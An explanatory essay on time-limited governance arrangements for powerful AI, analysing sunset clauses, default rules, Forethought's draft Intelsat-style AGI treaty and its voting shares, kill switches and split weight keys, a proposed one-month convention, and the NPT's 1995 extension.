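# Time-limited governance arrangements for powerful AI

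## What a time-limited arrangement consists of

A time-limited arrangement is a set of rules or powers that ends, or that somebody must decide on again, at a date or event fixed in advance. Legislatures have long written taxes, army budgets and emergency powers this way. Some proposals and laws for advanced artificial intelligence now take the same form. For example, the draft treaty that accompanies Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would set up an international body to build AGI, and one clause makes the whole treaty interim. The members would have to make "definitive arrangements" no more than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

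AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term people define in quite different ways. Forethought, a research organisation, reserves it for AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, and do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

The clause has most of the parts that any such arrangement needs. The clock is the five years, with 2045 as a backstop. The milestone, meaning the event that moves the arrangement to its next stage, is the development of AGI. The judge is an expert committee, which decides, if necessary, when that has happened. The review is the negotiation of definitive arrangements. The draft lacks a default rule, which would settle what happens at the deadline if the members reach no decision. If they are still negotiating at the end of 2045, one government could cite the clause to claim that the interim terms have expired,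 and another could cite it to claim that they continue.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and members of Forethought's project would need its approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that a large enough burst of AI progress would quickly take the world from AGI to superintelligence, though they add that nobody knows how fast such a burst would be or how long it would last.

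### Dates, events and judgments

The simplest way to end an arrangement is to set a date. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, a study of sunset clauses (provisions under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it), take two examples from American pandemic law. One provision expired on 30 September 2020, while another ran "during the national emergency", however long that turned out to be. With a fixed date, nobody has to judge whether the arrangement has ended, but whoever picks the date may pick one that suits them. Congress set the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish attacks on the government, to expire when John Adams's presidency ended, so his successor would not be able to use it.

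A time limit tied to an event follows the technology more closely than one tied to a date, but somebody has to declare that the event has happened. Aviation has a well-developed version in DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft systems. A tool that changes must qualify again, and a tool whose surroundings change loses its approval unless the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) proposes the same treatment for AI governance documents. The paper promotes its author's own framework, but the aviation rule is a useful model because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

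Other arrangements end when somebody judges that conditions are right. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed and put in place proper safeguards. This kind of ending fits a rule's purpose best, because the rule ends when the danger does. It also gives the judge a great deal of power. A judge who is never satisfied can make a temporary halt permanent, and a judge under commercial or military pressure may end it too soon.

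Drafters can combine these endings. The 2045 date in Forethought's clause prevents a committee from putting off the final negotiation indefinitely by refusing to declare AGI. The five-year clock matters only if AGI arrives before 2040, because otherwise the 2045 date comes first.

### What happens if nobody decides

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law formally differs from a permanent one only in its default, which is to expire rather than continue. The legislature can still vote to extend a temporary law or to repeal either kind. But passing legislation is hard, so the side that the default favours has a large advantage.

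Suppose a country requires a regulator's approval before anyone trains a model above some amount of compute. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a term of 24 months. When the term runs out, 45 of the legislature's 100 members want to keep the rule, 40 want to drop it, and 15 want a different rule that neither larger group will accept. No option gets the 51 votes it needs. Under an expiry default, the requirement ends on 1 January 2029, although only 40 members wanted that. Under a continuation default, it stays in force, although 55 members would prefer something else.

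This assumes that the 15 hold out, and they might not. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) models renewal and finds that it depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that applies if the temporary one expires, not on the temporary policy itself. Suppose six of the 15 dislike the approval rule. If they dread having no rule, an expiry default pushes them to vote for renewal, but if they could live with no rule, they can let it expire.

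Both defaults have been used in practice. In Texas, a state agency under review ends unless lawmakers act. The agency first evaluates itself, and then the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission analyse it. The commission holds public hearings and sends its recommendations to the legislature. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), the commission reviewed 13 state bodies this way in 2024 and 2025. The governments that founded Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, chose the opposite default in 1964. They aimed to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970, but Article XV of their treaty kept the interim terms in effect until permanent ones replaced them, even if that happened later (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966).

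Defaults can also be more elaborate. Underhill and Ayres describe a conditional sunset, under which a law lapses unless an evaluation finds that it works. A good result might merely permit renewal, so that the law still lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it, or it might keep the law in force without a vote. A default can also tighten a rule automatically. In the invented example, the compute limit might fall to a tenth of its level on 1 January 2029 unless the legislature voted otherwise, so the companies would then be the ones who needed 51 votes.

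### Reasons for making rules temporary

The simplest reason for a time limit is uncertainty about what governance will be needed later. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects that the period after the transition to advanced AI may need very different governance, perhaps broader and perhaps much lighter, and holds that nobody can predict which, partly because AI may change what governments can do. MacAskill and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion from a more extreme scenario, in which the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. They argue that designing such a government well is very hard, and that people will do it better later, after more thought and with the help of advanced AI.

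Temporary rules may also be easier to agree on. Some arithmetic from Gersen shows why. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to somebody, and each year's benefit counts for only δ times as much as the year before. A law that lasts for ever is then worth *v*/(1 − δ), and a law that lasts *n* years is worth *v*(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, the permanent law is worth 10*v* and a five-year law about 4.1*v*. The same sums apply to harm, so an opponent of the five-year law has less than half as much to fight about. (All this leaves out the chance of early repeal or of renewal, as Gersen says.)

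The calculation treats every year as equally important, which may be badly wrong for AI. If someone builds AGI during the five-year term, nearly all of what is at stake could fall within that term, and making the arrangement temporary would concede very little.

Evidence that time limits help secure agreement is mixed, even for ordinary laws. Underhill and Ayres report a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009, in which 13% of the bills with time limits passed, compared with 5% of those without. That gap does not show why the time-limited bills did better. Underhill and Ayres then ran an experiment with 1,639 American adults, who read proposed laws with no sunset clause, an ordinary one or a conditional one. The clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more supportive of conservative laws, but did not make conservatives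 more supportive of liberal ones. This result counts against the idea that an end date softens opposition in general, but time limits could still help in negotiations, since the participants were members of the public rather than legislators or diplomats.

The remaining reason is that people can learn between one decision and the next. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Gersen quotes Alexander Hamilton's argument that this would make Congress deliberate afresh on whether to keep an army and give the opposition a regular occasion to warn the public. Gersen adds that early fears have time to fade, and that staged decisions are most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong, while a permanent law does better when it is likely to be right. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, disputes the general claim and finds that sunset provisions do not tend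 to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Both could be right about different laws. Setting an end date does not by itself produce data, so somebody has to commission an evaluation, as Congress did in 1994 when it banned certain assault weapons for ten years and told the Attorney General to study the effect on crime.

Hamilton's two years may suit an army better than AI. Ball estimated in April 2025 that a capability which is expensive today becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months. At that rate, its cost falls to around a hundredth between two-yearly reviews, and small companies can afford what only the largest could before. Developers also change their methods. Ball notes that many legal thresholds predate reasoning models, which get much of their ability from further training after the initial run. Those thresholds would not have covered such models, he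 says, even though they were plainly at the frontier. Developers can go through several generations of models in two years, so the evaluation a legislator reads may well describe systems that nobody uses any more.

An end date can even slow the correction of a faulty law. Gersen asks why anyone would spend political effort on repealing a law in its second year if it will expire in its third. The wait does little damage with most subjects, but a frontier AI rule that everyone knows is faulty might stay in place through the months that matter most because its critics are waiting for it to expire.

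### Lapse and entrenchment

People distrust temporary arrangements for opposite reasons. Some fear lapse, meaning that oversight ends at the deadline although the reason for it remains. In 2004, Congress let the assault weapons ban expire simply by not renewing it, despite proposals to make it permanent. Whether that counts as lapse or as the intended result of the clause depends on one's view of the ban. A sunset clause requires a legislature to act again to keep a rule, and a deadlocked or busy legislature may fail to do so even when most of its members support the rule. Companies that expect this have some reason to wait out a 24-month rule instead of investing in compliance.

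Others fear entrenchment, in which the temporary arrangement, or whoever holds power under it, becomes hard to remove. Changing the default tends to trade one danger for the other, because default expiry makes a lapse more likely and default continuation makes entrenchment more likely. But entrenchment can happen in at least three ways, and the choice of default helps more with some than with others.

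A time limit can fail if renewal becomes a habit. When the deadline arrives, people who have come to rely on the rule ask for an extension, and the legislature grants it with little scrutiny. Quandt's study of American states from 1963 to 2022, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, concludes that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* calls the study the most rigorous test to date, but Quandt is the institute's chief economist, so outside confirmation would be welcome. Keeping renewal active is also expensive. An older survey cited by Underhill and Ayres found that twelve states had given up their sunset reviews, citing the cost, the lobbying and the disappointing number of agencies that closed.

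Entrenchment can also happen because the incumbents grow strong enough to refuse change, even if nobody else thinks the interim terms are good. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made a promise to renegotiate Intelsat's terms worth having. The United States still tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) concedes that the bargain may not carry over to AI. If American dominance in AI grows with time, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence for early control. A government that expects to be dominant could also make the promise at little risk and ignore it when it falls due. An expiry default would take away that government's votes and offices under the treaty, but it would do much less about the data centres on its territory.

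Facts on the ground are even harder to deal with, because they can make a review ineffective even when everyone conducts it in good faith. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and others have copied them, no later rule can recall every copy. MacAskill and Hadshar worry about a more extreme case, which they call speculative. The first project to build AGI would decide what its systems are loyal to and, if superintelligence followed quickly, might then automate nearly the whole economy, disarm rival powers and seize the resources of space. The important steps would come soon after AGI, so a clause that allows up to five years from that point could delay the negotiation until there was little left to decide.

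## An interim treaty for an international AGI project, modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's draft treaty takes its working name, "Intelsat for AGI", and much of its design from the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Intelsat's founders also promised to replace their interim terms with definitive ones. The definitive terms came three years late and ended the United States' majority and its veto. Whether an AGI project would end the same way depends a good deal on why the United States accepted those terms.

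### Intelsat's interim years

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company to work with other countries on a global satellite system. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim terms. Forethought's history of Intelsat explains that the American government was in a hurry because it was losing the space race and wanted a quick success. It also wanted to act before AT&T, the telephone company, which planned its own system that would have served mainly rich countries. Leaving the permanent terms for later saved the negotiators much argument.

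Each member's votes were proportional to its quota, which was its share of the costs. The American quota was 61.0%, according to the annex that the UK Foreign Office published with the treaty. Later members could hold at most 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below 0.83 × 61.0%, or about 50.6%. (The history gives the original quota as 60.1%, which looks like a slip, because newcomers could then have pushed the United States below half.)

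Under a simple majority rule, the United States could have decided everything alone. The treaty therefore listed fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, in which the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. At the start this meant 73.5 votes. The other members had 39 between them, so they could never act without the United States, which in turn needed some of their votes. After 60 days of deadlock, the margin on some of these questions fell to 8.5 points, the combined quota of Canada, Japan and Australia. With those three countries' support, the United States could then act without any European votes. In practice the members settled most questions unanimously.

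The treaty set a timetable for the renegotiation as well as a target date. The members' committee had to report on the options by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to convene a conference. Governments started work early. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* includes an American contribution on the definitive arrangements dated 3 October 1967, more than a year before the report was due. The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened on 24 February 1969, both on time.

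Agreement took much longer. Delegates spent the 26 days of the first conference on an agenda, rules of procedure and a committee to reduce the number of rival proposals. The second conference opened in February 1970, after the target date of 1 January had passed. Japan and Australia then offered a compromise, a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft, and a final conference agreed the text in May 1971. The new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, three years and six weeks late. The interim terms stayed in force until then, so an American majority that the founders had planned to end after a little over five years lasted eight and a half.

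The United States could have prolonged the interim terms. According to the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, published by the United Nations in 1981, the new terms needed acceptance by two-thirds of the member states, which together had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so the interim terms would have continued until it accepted new ones. Other governments could have withdrawn on three months' notice, but they had no comparable system to join.

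The United States accepted terms that greatly reduced its control. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and any excess was divided equally among the others. A substantive decision could pass in either of two ways. The first required at least four governors (the members' representatives) with two-thirds of the votes, so a country with 40% could block this route alone. The second required all but three of the governors, whatever their voting shares, so the United States needed three allies to block a decision and no longer had a veto of its own. COMSAT also lost the management of the system in 1979, after a further six-year contract. The 1971 agreement had set a deadline for each step of that handover: a study begun within one year, recommendations within four and a decision within five.

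The United States gave way while it still had a technical lead, though everyone had expected that lead to shrink. Europe did not have a satellite launcher of its own until 1979, six years after the new terms took effect. But the United States had other reasons not to refuse. A global satellite system needs ground stations in other countries, so the Americans still needed foreign consent. They had also set up Intelsat largely to win friends during the Cold War, and insisting on the interim terms would have lost them some of that goodwill.

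American officials had also already got what they most wanted from the interim years. The important early choice was the type of satellite, and they wanted geostationary ones, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, so that poorer countries could join. Intelsat launched its first in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. The definitive agreement changed who governed the system but kept the system itself. This was a fair bargain for satellites, but the equivalent early choices for AGI would include what the systems are loyal to, and the members may not be able to revisit those choices.

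### The draft treaty and its clock

The philosopher William MacAskill attached his draft of the AGI treaty to a note that he describes as work in progress and expects to be wrong in many details. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan's factories are also vital to that industry, but Taiwan would not be a founder because MacAskill hopes that leaving it out would make China more likely to join. Other governments and very large companies could join later by buying equity.

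The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Countries that stayed outside but respected the training limit would receive some equity, access to certain models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any country that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. Unlike agreements to halt development, the project would eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill wants its lead to be large enough that it can slow down or stop at dangerous moments, and he would accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange.

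If the expert committee found that the project had developed AGI in 2030, the members would have until 2035 to make definitive arrangements. If AGI came in 2042, the 2045 backstop would leave them about three years. Intelsat needed four years from its first conference to the day its new terms took effect. At that pace, talks would have to open by 2031 in the first case and by 2041, before AGI existed, in the second. The draft does nothing to ensure that talks start in time. It lacks the parts of Intelsat's timetable that worked, which were a required report, a party responsible for convening a conference and a date for talks to begin.

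The definition of AGI could cause a longer delay than the five years. MacAskill points out that his bar is high. AI might automate AI research well before it could repair a roof for less than a roofer charges, so recursive self-improvement could be far advanced while the committee still correctly found that AGI had not arrived. The draft also leaves open who would appoint the committee. Its list of major decisions does not include appointments, so the United States could probably make them alone.

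### Counting the votes

Each member's share of the votes in the project would equal its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. These include which company builds AGI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, what limits to put on the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and how to enforce and amend the treaty.

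If every share carries a vote, all the other members together have 48%, so they cannot reach the two-thirds needed for a major decision without the United States. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The eight other founders together hold 0.3 points more than that, which is enough provided that all eight agree.

But companies and individuals could buy equity without voting rights, and the draft does not specify whether their shares would still count towards the total. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit only for members.

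| Shares that count as votes | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | Yes |

The third row would apply if companies bought the whole 23%, or if the project had not yet sold any of it, as on its first day. The United States could then amend the treaty by itself, including the clause that makes it interim. Intelsat's drafters avoided this by setting their threshold a fixed margin above the largest member's votes, so it moved with the American share.

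The main text of MacAskill's note has a safeguard that would also work. It requires major decisions to have the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) in addition to two-thirds of the vote share. Four smaller founders could then block the United States however the shares were counted. The treaty text in the appendix omits the founding-member rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Restoring the rule is probably the most useful correction to the appendix, since that is what governments would sign.

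Even with the founders' rule, the United States could refuse any new terms. The draft has no separate procedure for adopting the definitive arrangements, and if they count as an amendment, they need American votes. Enforcement is also a major decision, so if the United States broke the treaty, the other members would need American consent to enforce it.

The draft has no default rule for a failed negotiation, so the interim terms could either continue or expire. If they continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its majority. If they expired, the other members would lose their votes and the shared limit on training, while half of the project's computing power would still be on American soil. The other founders would have the remaining half on their territory, which would be of some value to them. Still, in either case the United States has less to fear from a missed deadline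 than they do, so it has less reason to compromise.

### The argument for an interim government of the world

MacAskill and Hadshar argue for interim terms because the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. By default, the project's governing board would control the AGI and the later systems it helps build. If progress from that point is fast enough, the board gains what they call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

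In the world-government scenario, a badly designed board would be a problem for everybody, possibly permanently, so MacAskill and Hadshar would leave the lasting design for later. They claim only that this scenario makes interim terms more desirable than they would otherwise be, not that such terms are desirable all things considered.

Voting provides another reason for an end date. They want each country's voting power to be fixed, because after AGI a population could grow very quickly, whether through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country would take over. But fixed shares go out of date. A country might hold 5% of the votes for centuries after its share of the world's population had fallen to almost nothing or risen to half. They acknowledge this tension and treat it as a reason to keep the first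 arrangements temporary.

The proposal also calls for several governments to be in charge, so that no single leader can turn the project into an autocracy before the interim period ends. A deliberately simple model illustrates the reasoning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If *n* leaders would have to join together to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four leaders.

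That number understates the risk under the draft treaty, because one country is enough to decide any question that needs only a simple majority. For those questions, *n* is 1 and the chance is back to 20%. The calculation also depends on the leaders' inclinations being independent. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on the essay, argued that people often agree more with foreigners who share their politics than with their own compatriots. If so, the same movement could win elections in several member countries at about the same time, and the founders might fail together.

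### Whether a dominant project would renegotiate

The main objection to the interim clause follows from the argument for it. MacAskill and Hadshar write that a project with a decisive strategic advantage could give power back to other people, but "that would be the project's choice". Whether to renegotiate on time would also be the project's choice. In their earlier history of Intelsat for Forethought, they list as a question for future work whether anyone can enforce a commitment once one member has such an advantage.

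The case for interim terms is strongest if progress is very fast, but that is also when the promise is hardest to enforce, because only the strongest member will be able to decide whether to keep it. If progress is slower, or several countries stay close to the front, the project's members will still need one another in year five, and Intelsat is a reasonable guide to what they will do.

The smaller founders would have some leverage at the start, because they could withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China instead. According to the history, however, American dependence on these suppliers could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. Under the clause, the smaller founders would negotiate the permanent terms later, when they may have lost this leverage.

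MacAskill proposes two technical protections against an American takeover. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. He proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and the treaty text in the note's appendix mentions neither protection.

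Splitting a key is a solved mathematical problem. One standard method hides the key in a polynomial of degree five and gives each of the nine founding governments one point on the curve. Any six governments can combine their points to recover the curve and the key, but five would learn nothing about the key because their points are consistent with every possible one.

However, nobody can run an ordinary AI model while its weights stay encrypted. The chips need the unencrypted weights, and a government that controls the building could try to copy them. Secure hardware can make this harder, but the project would be running its models every day for as long as five years, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Training has the same weakness, because a new model's weights are on the project's chips before anyone has split them into parts. The scheme therefore protects stored models much better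 than models in use, which would include the most valuable ones.

Kill switches act on running systems, so they cover some of what the encryption misses. But they depend on equipment inside the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. A US government that planned a takeover would presumably disable the switches on its territory before announcing it. The other founders could then shut down the data centres elsewhere. That would be a setback for the US, but it would not stop a capable model in the American half.

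MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could shut down everything. If New Zealand's prime minister could do so alone, the United States would find it hard to abuse its position, but any of nine governments could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions. If several leaders had to agree, a takeover might succeed before they reached a decision.

A threat to use the switches may also become less believable with time. Shutting down an experimental system in its first month would do little harm, but by the fifth year the founders' hospitals, power grids and armies might depend on the project's models, and a government that used the switch would be hurting its own citizens. This is a reason to hold the negotiation soon after AGI arrives, while the threat is still believable.

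Both protections guard the founders against one another. They don't protect India, Brazil or anyone else outside the nine, and they wouldn't stop the founders from jointly deciding to keep the interim terms. The draft is also meant to appeal to the US government, which is the one most able to ignore the deadline. Part of MacAskill's case to that government is that the plan lets the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". He may well be right that no other plan would interest the Americans, but a government that joined to entrench its dominance would have little enthusiasm for renegotiating the terms.

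Drafters could improve the treaty by tying its technical controls to the deadline. For example, the founders' parts of the key might stop working at the end of the interim period unless six founders had approved the definitive terms. Every member, including the United States, would then lose something if the deadline passed without that approval. This would not help if somebody had already copied the weights, so it would discourage members from breaking their promises but could not prevent it.

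A government might also keep its word because its leaders believed in the agreement, or because the sacrifice looked small beside enormous new wealth. Intelsat is some evidence for this, since the United States accepted the 1971 terms when it could have blocked them. But that meant giving up only votes in a satellite company, and there is no precedent for giving up control of the world, as an AGI project with a decisive advantage would have to do.

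### A convention in one month

Countries could also avoid the objection by negotiating before anyone has a decisive advantage. Under a separate proposal from Forethought, the United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion begins, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up technological progress, including in AI itself. During that month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights.

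A panel of experts would decide when the month begins, using benchmarks for AI performance, investment and economic growth as guidelines. It has to begin late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI can help with the drafting, but early enough that no country is far more powerful than the rest. Other governments can then still make threats that matter, such as withholding essential equipment. The convention's timing is better than the interim treaty's, which allows up to five years from the arrival of AGI, by which time those threats may be empty.

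The convention's delegates would have one month to draft treaties on limits to AI development, new weapons, the resources of space and the oceans, the rights of digital beings, and the protection of democracy once armies and police forces no longer need people. Intelsat's first conference took almost that long, and it produced an agenda and a preparatory committee. The proposal's best answer is that governments, knowing the convention was coming, would do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions. AI might also help a great deal by then. The delegates could extend the month, but the proposal does not specify who would have to agree. Without agreement, development would resume, which would suit whoever is ahead.

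Forethought answers several objections to its proposal. The most serious is that the treaties would lack force because the United States would soon have all the power anyway. Forethought replies that the United States might comply regardless, and that the convention could set up a way to enforce them, such as moving further AI development into an international project. This again raises the question of the kill switches and split weights. The proposal also cites narrower treaties that have worked better than the League of Nations did, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though none of them had to restrain a country that was about to become far more powerful than all others.

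A month's pause could be valuable if the intelligence explosion takes months or a few years, which is Forethought's best guess. If it takes days or weeks, the delegates may arrive too late unless the pause begins automatically. A leading country that is only a few weeks ahead of its rivals will not want to stop for a month. One reader worried instead that governments would wait for an explosion that never came and neglect the dangers that build up gradually.

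### Treaties in the drawer and shares in the company

Both proposals ask governments to commit before the crisis. Anton Leicht argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025) that this is close to impossible, and cited the plan for an AI organisation modelled on Intelsat as a recent example of the mistake. At that time, the plan was only a general model and the treaty had not been drafted.

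He first argued that the United States needed little from other countries because it could regulate its own AI companies whenever it liked. In the 1960s it had been willing to make concessions to its allies to lead the free world, but he thought it no longer was. Inspections would also force governments to reveal secrets about models that they increasingly regarded as strategic assets. Smaller countries had neither the leverage nor the expertise to push an agreement through by themselves.

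These problems get worse the longer negotiations last. Governments disagree about how important AI is, and they change their minds whenever the technology surprises them. A negotiation that starts out about deepfakes and jobs may end up being about weapons, and by then more senior politicians have taken over and see little reason to respect what the officials agreed.

An end date helps with some of this. Governments that expect to change their minds can sign for five years more easily than permanently, and they need not decide now what they will want after AGI. But an end date does not address Leicht's point on incentives, because a country that wants nothing from an agreement will not sign a short one either.

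MacAskill concedes that many of the demands in his plan are far from politically realistic now. He thinks this could change quickly if governments came to believe that AGI was near and that they might lose everything to whoever built it first. He wrote the draft to have something ready in case an event suddenly changed the politics, and he is more confident that such preparation is worthwhile than that the project is a good idea.

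This is fairly close to what Leicht recommends. Leicht expects international agreements on AI to follow a shock, such as a serious cyberattack or the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, and he wants experts to have proposals ready beforehand. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which addressed one danger from one country. He wants the proposals to be narrow and modular, so that tired leaders at a late-night summit can adopt one piece and ignore the rest.

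The draft treaty's training limit, voting shares, trade penalties and renegotiation clause all depend on one another, but negotiators at a rushed summit could easily adopt the first three and leave out the last. If Leicht is right about how these agreements will come about, the end date and a default rule for missing it should fit in a short clause that can be added to any of them without the rest of the treaty.

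Another alternative, the open global investment model, would not need a new institution. One or more companies would build AGI under ordinary government regulation, and people and governments worldwide would buy shares in them. The country where a company is based would promise not to nationalise it or tax its profits away. Foreign governments could buy large holdings, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and the company could spread its data centres across several countries so that no government could easily seize them all. Much of the model's appeal is that it is close to what already exists.

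The model has no interim period and no set date for renegotiation. Control changes gradually as investors trade and vote their shares, and governments can change the regulations at any time. Supporters argue that property rights are older and better tested than anything a treaty conference could invent. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own part of the company, so they would stand to lose money if a government tried to seize it.

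The company model has no renegotiation deadline to miss, but like the interim treaty, it relies on a promise from the host government. A government that could ignore a renegotiation date could also seize a company, leaving its foreign shareholders with claims that no court could enforce. Foreign governments might seize the data centres on their own territory in return, which is roughly the protection that the treaty's other founders would have. The model also gives the most influence to people who can afford shares, and the richest 1% own nearly half of the world's wealth.

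MacAskill considers regulated private development a serious alternative to his own plan. He thinks it carries less risk of concentrated power but more risk of a race in which nobody has time to make the technology safe. He only tentatively prefers the international project, and the weakness of the renegotiation clause is a reason to be more tentative still. Much of the project's advantage over a purely American one comes from the limits it puts on the United States, and at the deadline those limits would hold only as far as the other members could enforce them.

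## Three earlier arrangements with end dates: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, New START and US surveillance law

Intelsat's interim terms outlived their target date because the treaty kept them in force until the members agreed on something else. Three other arrangements with end dates turned out differently. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely. In February 2026 the United States and Russia let New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expire. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it for a few years at a time.

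### The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives up its end date

The NPT came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. The five countries that had exploded one before 1967 could keep theirs, and in return promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. Inspectors could check whether a country was secretly building a bomb, but the promise to disarm had no deadline and it was hard to check whether countries were negotiating in good faith.

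The treaty had an end date of sorts, which gave the non-nuclear countries some leverage over the five nuclear ones. Article X required the members to hold a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The conference could not end the treaty at once. The article had no default rule, so nobody could be sure what would happen if neither option won.

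The decision needed a majority of all the members, which in 1995 meant 90 countries. The five nuclear powers had no veto over the extension, although each has one over amendments, which need a majority that includes all five. In principle, 90 non-nuclear countries could have extended the treaty for another ten years and told the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals in that time.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists three rival proposals. Canada proposed extending the treaty indefinitely, and its proposal had 111 sponsors by the end. Indonesia and 13 other countries wanted rolling periods of 25 years, and Mexico made a separate proposal. Canada had collected at least 90 sponsors by the third week, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

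Even so, most delegates wanted to avoid a vote because they thought such an important decision should have everyone's support. They also could not agree on a voting procedure. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, solved both problems by asking the delegates to agree that a majority of countries wanted the treaty to last for ever, rather than that it should. A majority plainly did want this. Nobody objected, and the decision passed without a vote.

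Delegates raised objections a few minutes later, when they explained their positions. Syria said it could not accept the extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty. Malaysia denied that there was any consensus and thought the extension would have lost a secret ballot. That would have required at least 22 of the 111 sponsors of Canada's proposal to abandon it, and more if any other country had voted for it. Some governments had probably signed to please a powerful ally, but 22 would be a lot of defections.

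### What the non-nuclear countries got for it

Indonesia and South Africa had insisted on conditions for extending the treaty. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the extension as one part of a package of three decisions and a resolution.

Another part of the package strengthened the reviews. Under the original treaty, members had to review the treaty once, after five years, and a majority could ask for further conferences at five-year intervals. The package committed members to a conference every five years, with three preparatory meetings before each. Each conference was to look forward as well as back. A Canadian ambassador described the aim as "permanence with accountability".

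The package also included a disarmament programme. The members would finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by September 1996 and negotiate a treaty on the materials used in bombs, and the nuclear powers would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. To win over the Arab states, the conference endorsed a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

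The test ban was the only item in the programme with a deadline, and negotiators finished it on time, although it has still not come into force. There is still no treaty on bomb materials. The deadline may be only part of the reason negotiators finished the test ban on time, because talks on it had begun before the conference.

Little in the extension's wording suggests that it was conditional on the rest of the package, though many people have argued that it was, partly because the conference adopted the other two decisions first. The draft that the United Nations (1995) circulated mentions the other decisions in its preamble, but the sentence that extends the treaty gives just one reason, that "a majority exists" in favour. There is also no procedure for revoking the extension if the nuclear powers break their side of the bargain. Restoring an end date would take an amendment, which any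 of the five nuclear powers could veto. The non-nuclear countries therefore used up the only power over the treaty's terms that they could exercise without the nuclear powers' consent.

### Whether the reviews had any force

The reviews did produce some commitments. Members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and on 22 actions in 2010, but on nothing of substance in 2005. Every review since 2010 has failed.

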